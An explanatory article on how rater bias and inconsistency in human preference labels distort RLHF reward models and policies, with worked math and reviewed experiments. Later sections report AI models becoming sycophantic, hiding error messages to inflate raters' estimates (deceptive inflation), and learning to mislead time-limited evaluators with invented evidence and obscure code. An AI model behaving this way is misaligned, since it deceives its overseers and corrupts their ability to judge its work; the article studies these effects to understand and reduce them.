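# Rater bias and inconsistency in the preference data used to align AI models

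## How human ratings are used to train AI models

Rater bias and inconsistency are faults in the human judgements that developers use to train AI models. A language model first learns from a very large body of writing to predict text, after which it can produce both good and bad answers. To steer it towards the good ones, a developer pays raters (also called annotators or labelers) to compare its answers and say which they prefer. The main way to use these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that score highly on a measure based on raters' choices.

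The basic method has no step for distinguishing careful judgements from careless ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research on the risks of AI, training can amplify even slight imperfections in human feedback. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) similarly warns that the errors people make when judging under time pressure end up in the trained system. These general warnings do not establish how large the effect is.

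Some training needs no raters, because a program can check the answer to a sum or run tests on code. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as when choosing the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones. In *Position*, a conference paper on whether ratings reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that human feedback may matter less as automatic checks become more common, but say it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

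### From one comparison to a trained model

A rater reads a prompt, such as a request to explain a tax rule, and picks which of two model-written answers she prefers. The record of her choice is called a preference label. OpenAI used such labels to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors, selected by a screening test, and had them rank four to nine answers per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can add many bad labels to the data.

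The labels then train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. To get from choices to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

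If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label pulls the gap between A's and B's scores in the direction of the rater's choice, and the pull is stronger when the reward model gave that choice a lower probability. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, a label for A pulls with a strength of 0.27 and a label for B with a strength of 0.73. If 100 raters judge this pair and 73 pick A, their 73 weaker pulls balance the 27 stronger ones, and the gap stays at 1 regardless of why the other 27 picked B.

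A comparison also records which answer the rater preferred, but not by how much. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one type of answer is always worth 1 to the rater. Another type is worth 10, but the rater notices its merit only 40% of the time and otherwise counts it as worth nothing. The rater therefore chooses the first type in 60% of comparisons between the two, although the second is worth at least four times as much on average.

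In the last step the developer trains the policy, which is the language model itself, against the reward model. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater needs to look at these answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the aim as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

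The first term is the average score of the policy's answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the policy as it was before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense.

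$\beta$ determines how much a given score gap changes the model. In the ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues start from, the odds of producing A rather than B equal the starting odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. A score gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73-to-27 split among raters, multiplies the odds by about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5. When $\beta$ is 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so the model almost always produces A rather than B.

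Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same labels without a separate reward model. It raises the policy's probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and the same penalised objective, so wrong labels distort its training too.

### Who supplies the labels

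Crowd workers take short tasks on open platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, often for a fixed payment per item. Contractors do similar work for vendors such as Scale AI, which recruit raters and sell the finished data to developers. Lambert puts a typical contract at around $500,000 and reports that buyers receive the data in batches and discard much of the early data while they narrow their goals and methods. Domain experts judge material that lay people cannot. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) gives the example of medical images, which need a medical professional to label them.

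Ordinary users supply labels too, usually without pay. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side. Visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing models, vote for one of two answers or declare a tie.

The remaining source is the LLM judge, a language model that rates answers in place of a person. Anthropic's constitutional AI, for example, has a model criticise and revise answers under a written set of rules. The process still depends on human judgement, since people write the rules and decide whether the judge is any good. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that LLM judges inherit the assumption that a human rating measures something stable.

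Little is public about how the work is divided among these groups in 2026. Lambert calls collecting and processing such data the most opaque part of the training that follows the first stage. Contracts often restrict what a buyer may release, and very few open models come with both their human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. He does not say what share of labels comes from humans or machines, and he lists the balance between them as an open question in the field.

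### Why raters disagree

Raters often disagree about the same pair of outputs. Agreement rates ranged from 63% to 77% in the early projects that Casper and colleagues list. A split such as 73 to 27 can have quite different causes.

Suppose that all 100 raters would pick A on a careful reading, but 27 of them misread or clicked the wrong button. These mistakes are random error. They don't consistently favor one kind of response, and A's lead becomes more certain as more labels are collected.

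Suppose answer B is more accurate, but answer A is longer and most raters mistake length for quality. Adding a thousand raters who share this bias would produce the same wrong result with greater confidence. The bias is also hard to notice because raters who share it agree with each other. It shows up as disagreement only when some raters don't have it, or when someone checks the labels against a careful expert's.

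Finally, suppose a user asks for a view on abortion, A declines to take a side, and B takes one. Seventy-three raters want neutrality and 27 want a straight answer. The two groups hold different values, and neither has made a mistake. The reward model still fits the same gap of 1 as before. Casper and colleagues object that current methods treat such differences as noise, so the majority wins, possibly at the expense of under-represented groups.

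Whether a minority label is an error depends partly on what the developer wanted from the rater. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. First, raters may apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers can overrule them and treat disagreement as noise. Second, raters may provide evidence. If they disagree on a question of fact, some of them are wrong, but if the question is what a community finds offensive, the spread of answers is part of the result. Third, raters may hold a kind of authority as a representative sample of the public, in which case disagreement has to be settled by a fair decision rule. A high agreement rate is a sensible target for the first role but a poor one for the third, and Coyne finds that developers seldom state which role they have in mind.

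Some disagreement that appears to be about values comes from the wording of the task. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that each rater may apply their own interpretation consistently, so asking the same rater again will not reveal the problem. The solution in that case is to write clearer instructions.

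### What psychologists know about unstable answers

Survey researchers found unstable answers long before AI developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave effectively random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such answers, from people who hold no opinion on the matter, are called non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues found a likely case in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, where one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

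Some ratings reflect a real preference, but one that changes with how or when the rater is asked. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose one option over another but then assign a higher number to the one they rejected. A rater does this if she picks the short answer in a side-by-side comparison but gives the long one more points when she scores each alone. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no settled ranking and construct a preference when asked, based on whatever seems relevant at the time. In the PRISM dataset, one rater scored a model's neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later seemed evasive.

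Wording can also affect ratings. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, an effect called framing. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, a rater gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems that were similar in meaning but phrased differently.

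Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgment to shift toward the first information they see. Gautam and Srinath see a risk of anchoring in tasks that reveal information in stages. For example, a rater who sees a suggested score of 80 before reading an answer may give it 75 when she would otherwise have given it 60. Satisficing means doing just enough to finish a task, as when a tired rater stops checking the content of two answers and picks the longer one.

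Researchers cannot identify these causes from a score alone. The rater who gave a greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have clicked without looking. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with the type of content, which inattention alone would not explain. They concede to the standard view that raters probably do hold stable preferences in the many comparisons where the answers clearly differ in quality. They also accept that a constructed preference can be worth training on, because someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. But they object that the same 75% could come from a person with no preference at all, or from one who reacts to the order of the answers.

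### When alignment researchers took up the problem

Developers knew from the start that raters could be unreliable, and Casper and colleagues set out the problem systematically in July 2023. Their survey covers the whole of RLHF, and much of its first part is about raters. Raters make mistakes because they lack time, attention or care, and payment per item gives them a reason to cut corners. Many raters can also make the same mistake. For example, asking them to choose text that meets certain constraints can lead many of them to prefer evasive answers.

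The survey divides problems into tractable ones, which better practice could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which need some other method. Simple mistakes are tractable. The fundamental problems include the difficulty of judging hard tasks even with unlimited time, the possibility that a model learns to mislead its raters, and the attempt to represent a diverse society with one score. Several of these classifications are matters of judgement, and Casper and colleagues call the distinction soft. A later paper, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), extends the concern about hard tasks to DPO as well as RLHF, because once a model's abilities exceed what people can evaluate, their feedback may reward answers that only look good.

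Google DeepMind's safety paper of April 2025 turned to psychology for a list of particular biases. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, name these:

- primacy and recency effects, or extra weight on what comes first or last
- egocentric bias, the habit of treating one's own views as the standard
- self-enhancement bias, a leaning towards what flatters oneself
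- acquiescence bias, a readiness to agree with whatever someone proposes
- risk-aversion
- myopia, or short-sighted judgement

Shah and colleagues suggest that egocentric bias may lead raters to endorse answers that match their own beliefs, and so contribute to sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user even when the user is wrong. Psychologists documented this and the other biases they list in other settings, and Shah and colleagues say only that the biases "likely" affect raters too. Reward models also have a known length bias, which they say could arise because raters like long answers for their own sake or because raters reward informative answers, which tend to be longer. They do not consider the list complete, and expect that other biases may begin to matter as AI improves and rating gets harder.

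## Theory: why some rater errors cancel and others grow

A rater who clicks the wrong button and a rater who overrates long answers both produce wrong labels, but these errors affect a reward model very differently. Simple arithmetic explains the difference, and also how the last step of training can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong bias in the policy.

### Random flips

Suppose a share $p$ of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and accidents then reverse a share $e$ of all labels, whichever answer the rater meant to pick. The share of labels that favour A becomes

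$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

Suppose A would win 80% of comparisons without rater errors ($p = 0.8$), but raters flip 20% of labels ($e = 0.2$). Correctly recorded votes for A make up 64% of the labels and flipped votes for B add 4%, so A's recorded win rate $q$ is 68%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, and it falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A still ranks ahead because $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, which preserves the order at any flip rate below one half, provided the developer has enough labels. Establishing A's lead with the same confidence takes nearly four times as many labels at 68% as at 80%.

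Flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. With a flip rate of 20%, no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons, however bad the alternative. A pair that careful raters would split 99 to 1 has a true gap of 4.60, which falls to 1.35. A near-tie of 55 to 45 keeps 60% of its gap. A reward model trained on these labels would rank a mediocre answer above a very bad one correctly but understate the difference between them.

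Whether errors cancel also depends on flips being equally common for all answers. Suppose careful raters prefer A to a third answer, C, 80% of the time, and prefer B to C 70% of the time. A is technical and raters misjudge it in 40% of comparisons, while B is simple and they misjudge it in only 10%. A then wins 56% of its comparisons with C, and B wins 66%. If the developer never compares A with B directly, B gets the higher score, even though no rater favoured simple answers. Errors pull every score towards the middle, so being hard to judge lowers a good answer's score and raises a bad one's.

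*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general proof that rater errors can cancel. If the errors in raters' estimates are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution is not too unusual, the learned scores rank the answers by their average value to raters. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, so researchers still have to measure how much flipped labels damage real models.

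### A bias that raters share

Suppose A is better than B by 0.3 on the reward model's scale, so unbiased raters would choose A 57% of the time. B is longer, and every rater unwittingly adds 0.5 to its score for length. B then leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of comparisons.

With 100 labels, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and the pair might look tied. With 10,000 labels, it is about one point, and B's lead is beyond doubt. Agreement rates would not reveal the bias, because two randomly chosen raters would agree on this pair between 50% and 52% of the time with or without it. Adding random flips at a rate of 20% would reduce B's share to 53%, but B would still lead.

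The same cause can produce either kind of error. Tiredness adds random error if raters make independent mistakes, but it adds to the shared bias if they all resort to judging responses by length.

### How training enlarges a small tilt

A 55-to-45 preference for the wrong answer might seem tolerable, since a model that copied it would still give the better answer 45% of the time. RLHF does not copy the raters' split, however, because a score gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues start from as a probability for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

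$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the reference model, and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The $\beta$ here is the reciprocal of the penalty strength that Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta$, so a larger value means stronger training.

Suppose a user is mistaken about something, and 20% of a model's answers agree with the mistake while 80% correct it. Suppose also that every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, the gap that would result if raters preferred the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. With $\beta = 4$, each agreeing answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^{4 \times 0.5}$, or about 7.4, relative to a correcting one. This raises the odds of agreement from 0.25 to 1.85, and the share of agreeing answers from 20% to about 65%. The share would be only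 29% at $\beta = 1$, and 93% at $\beta = 8$.

The length example works the same way. If the model initially wrote A and B equally often, then at $\beta = 4$ it would write B, the longer, worse answer, 69% of the time. With unbiased labels, it would have written A 77% of the time. The formula treats a score the same whether raters gave it for accuracy or for length. The multiplication that magnifies raters' mistakes also makes RLHF useful when they are right.

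Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, has a similar effect without changing the model. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of the gap may not matter. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly higher than every correcting one, a model that agreed 20% of the time would return an agreeing answer 59% of the time with four draws and 97% with sixteen. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, so the share of agreeing answers rises more slowly.

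### When preference labels make a model more sycophantic

Shapira and colleagues use the formula to work out when RLHF increases sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and let $A$ equal 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Their first theorem gives the change in the share of agreeing answers on a prompt as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

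with the covariance running over the answers the model gave before RLHF. It is positive exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight, $e^{\beta r}$, than correcting ones. The change also depends on how often the model already gives each kind of answer. A model that agreed with the false claim only 1% of the time would end at 7% in the earlier example, instead of 65%, so a model that is sure of its facts has some protection.

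When $\beta$ is small, the comparison of average weights reduces to a comparison of average scores. The mean reward gap, as Shapira and colleagues call it, is the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. If the gap is positive, mild training will increase agreement. Under stronger training, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. Starting from 20%, agreement rises to 36% at $\beta = 1$ but falls below 1% at $\beta = 4$, because the rare corrections that score 3 then make up most of the policy's answers.

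The gap itself has to come from the labels, and in particular from comparisons between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. Comparing two agreeing answers says nothing about how agreement fares against correction. For each mixed pair they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and then average:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1)}\right]$$

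If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, this mixed-pair bias statistic, $B$, equals the mean reward gap. If they fit it only roughly, $B$ guarantees a positive gap only when it is large enough to outweigh the misfit. In a four-answer example constructed in the paper, $B$ is 0.32 but the gap is −0.07.

Training does not always increase agreement when most raters prefer it. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are mild and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are outrageous and win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for a mild answer and −4.60 for an outrageous one, which gives a weighted average of −0.09. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement, because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

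In the same example, however, agreement falls only while $\beta$ is below about 0.1. Above that, it rises as the policy gives fewer outrageous answers and more mild ones. At $\beta = 4$, a model that initially agreed 20% of the time agrees 53% of the time. The mean gap is therefore a guide to the first small step of training, but it can be misleading about the rest.

### The test on public reward models

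Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions from SycophancyEval. In some prompts, the user states a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

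The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The figure was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models therefore scored corrections higher, on average, on most prompts. A reward model that gave no weight to either agreement or truth would score the agreeing answers higher on about half of the prompts by chance.

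The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a separate model. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts with a positive tilt and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. The separate model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

This is good evidence for the amplification step but weak evidence about raters. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so we would expect some match between tilt and outcome. The researchers also did not examine the labels behind the reward models. A small reward model may fail to identify the correct answer, and so could tilt towards agreement on some prompts even if its training data were unbiased. The two sets of answers also came from different instructions, one telling the model to support the user and the other to put accuracy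 first. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length and that the reward models may have responded to an encouraging style. Developers of commercial models often use much larger reward models, which may behave differently.

Raters may favour agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from prompt writers make models more sycophantic than labels from independent raters do, but they have not tested this. The conjecture is relevant to Arena, for example, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions.

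Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing agreement:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{\text{average weight of agreeing answers}}{\text{average weight of correcting answers}}\right\}$$

In the example where the share rose from 20% to 65%, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the gap and returns the share to 20%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the original model, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF produces. The penalty does not remove the original model's sycophancy. It also requires a way to detect agreement, including implied agreement, and a way to know that the user is wrong, which the raters may not have known. Shapira and colleagues proved these properties but did not train a model with the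 penalty.

### Preferences that run in a circle

So far each answer has had a score, even if the labels distorted it, but some sets of preferences fit no scores. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A.

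A reward model trained on such labels still assigns scores, but they depend on which pairs the developer happened to compare. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the three answers the same score. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, A scores 1.39 higher than C, although two thirds of raters would choose C over A. Leaving out a different pair makes B or C the winner. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses this example to show that the sampling of comparisons can decide which answer RLHF selects.

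It is harder to say how often this happens. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, some set of scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three answers and found that about 6% produced a cycle. With at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

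The theorem about large numbers of answers rests on strong assumptions. In one version, raters draw their rankings at random, with every ranking equally likely. In the other, better answers tend to rank higher, but there is a fixed limit on how much better any answer can be, so longer lists contain more near-equal answers. A cycle in a long list may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. A reward model will rank that fourth answer first if the developer compares every pair equally often.

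Random error can also create cycles, when a few flipped labels reverse the result of a close comparison. Collecting more labels would remove those cycles, but it would only confirm a cycle caused by groups of raters with different rankings.

Some researchers avoid scores and train directly on the probability that raters prefer one answer to another. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, and in the example above it gives each answer a third of the time. Pásztor and colleagues instead train a model to answer and then to improve on its answer, which in the example takes the user through all three answers in three attempts. In their trial with a small language model, judged by a model trained on human ratings, the improved answers beat those from Nash learning 59% of the time and those from ordinary RLHF 66% of the time. Both methods still depend on accurate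 labels, so if most raters overrate length, both will learn to favour it.

### Information missing from the label

A preference label doesn't record who the rater was, what mood she was in or how she understood the task. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the label but never reaches the reward model, including both differences in values and lapses of attention.

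Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10. The information is worth 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4, but the labels would be the same. The paper proves that no method can always use comparisons to rank responses by their average value, even with unlimited data.

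If all pairs of answers are equally likely to appear, the reward model instead learns to rank answers by how often each wins against the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival ranked below it. A known weakness of the Borda count is that voters can gain by lying. A rater who likes A best and fears that B will win can help A by voting against B, even when B is paired with a terrible answer. Raters could therefore have a reason to misreport, but the result doesn't show that they do.

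Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's public preference data to study a case where the hidden context is the question the rater was answering. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the less harmful answer in the other. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then had the models score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving harmful help, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher.

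| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that the labels conflicted. The better of their two versions scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of cases when it used the average of each range, but in only 13.4% when it used the low end, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers tested only the scoring of existing answers and did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

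### Raters who see only part of the work

In all these cases the rater saw what she was judging. When a model installs software or searches the web, she may see only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) shows that RLHF then favours whatever looks best to the rater, given her beliefs about what she cannot see.

In one of their examples, an assistant can try to install a program and can hide any error messages. Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, a failure with the error hidden is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees no error message must guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, she values the log with no error message at −0.6 and will prefer it to the visible error about 99% of the time. The visible error would score higher only if she put that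 chance above 83%. Lang and colleagues call the resulting behaviour deceptive inflation, in which the policy increases the rater's overestimate of its work and so looks better than a truly optimal policy would.

Suspicious raters create the opposite problem. In a second example, the assistant installs a package successfully, but by default the log records only errors. A rater who takes an empty log to mean that the assistant skipped the job will give it a low score. The assistant learns to print long reports that prove it did the work, even though she would rather not read them. This is overjustification, in which the policy does worse by the rater's own standards to stop her from underestimating it.

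Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not optimal under RLHF, the first policy must show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, that what happens fully determines what the rater sees, and that the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model given her beliefs. They consider this model of the rater optimistic. The same problems arise with DPO. Adding raters does not help if they all read the same log and interpret it the same way, because they then share the same bias.

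Knowing what raters believe would help in some cases. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the simulated rater's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck because, under their theory, the labels did not contain enough information. If two outcomes always look the same to a rater, only the average value she places on them can be inferred from her choices, and a reward model may give the wrong one a high score.

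## Experiments on how people judge AI answers

The calculations above assume that raters have some bias, such as a preference for longer answers. To find out which biases people actually have, researchers change one thing about the answers or the task and compare judgements with and without the change.

### Confident wording and factual errors

A rater who can't easily check a claim may go by how confident it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this by changing the tone of answers from five language models. The prompts asked for how-to advice, news summaries or product descriptions. A hidden instruction told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. A baseline version had no such instruction.

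The raters were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. One group marked errors in each answer, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Other groups scored the answers' overall quality or judged their tone. Because changing an answer's tone might also change how many errors it actually contained, the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

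| Tone the model was told to use | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. The pattern was the same for misrepresentation of information in the prompt, which raters found in 2.6% of assertive answers and the researchers found in 19.3%. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors raters reported.

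The weakest part of the experiment is the researchers' own check, which they admit is not strictly unbiased. It covered only about 60 answers per condition, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, so tone was not the only thing that changed. The raters' figures are majority verdicts from four people, so an error that only one of them noticed does not count, and individual raters may have caught more than the table suggests.

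In a separate test on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues compared one group's error marks with another group's overall scores. A refusal to answer lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less. Part of that difference may come from unreliable marks, which make any link with the scores look weaker than it is. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

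Answers that raters found more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could be because raters reward confidence or because better answers sound more confident. Llama 2, the only model tested that was trained with full RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. The researchers call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

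As an attention check, the 900-answer test included some pairs in which one answer had been written by the model for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. But they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Their low opinion of the answer seems to have led them to find other faults in it, which psychologists call a halo effect. Asking raters about accuracy separately from overall quality therefore does not fully separate the two.

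### Persuasive answers under a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

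The evaluators were more carefully chosen than most crowd workers. The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 20 students for the programming task. After a practice round, they kept 35 for reading and 10 for programming, dropping people who were careless, cheated or agreed with whatever the model argued. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They judged answers from the model before and after RLHF training without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice.

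For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model based on votes from Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

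| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained with RLHF, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In one of the reading conditions, their judgments were less accurate than random guessing. They worked at least as hard after RLHF. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the condition, made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result.

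The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before RLHF, evaluators could often spot a wrong argument, for instance because it defended answer A and then concluded in favour of B. After RLHF, wrong arguments were consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Programs became harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find because its structure was simpler.

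The time limit accounts for some of these errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, so evaluators would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute to finish one in three minutes. They had to skim for evidence instead, which may be why they were wrong over 40% of the time even before RLHF. The scoring also counted "not sure" as a rejection, so an evaluator who went from unsure to fairly confident in a wrong answer added a full approval to the total.

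### The dispute over how the models were trained

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious faults in the training code that cast doubt on how the persuasive answers came about (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, and the reward model received none of it. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check its answers, so training could reward little besides plausible arguments.

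Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the Arena reward model. Under roughly the original conditions, accuracy again failed to improve, and the policy gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers. They switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, gave it the full passages and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but brought back the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result seems to have depended on both the choice of model and the missing text.

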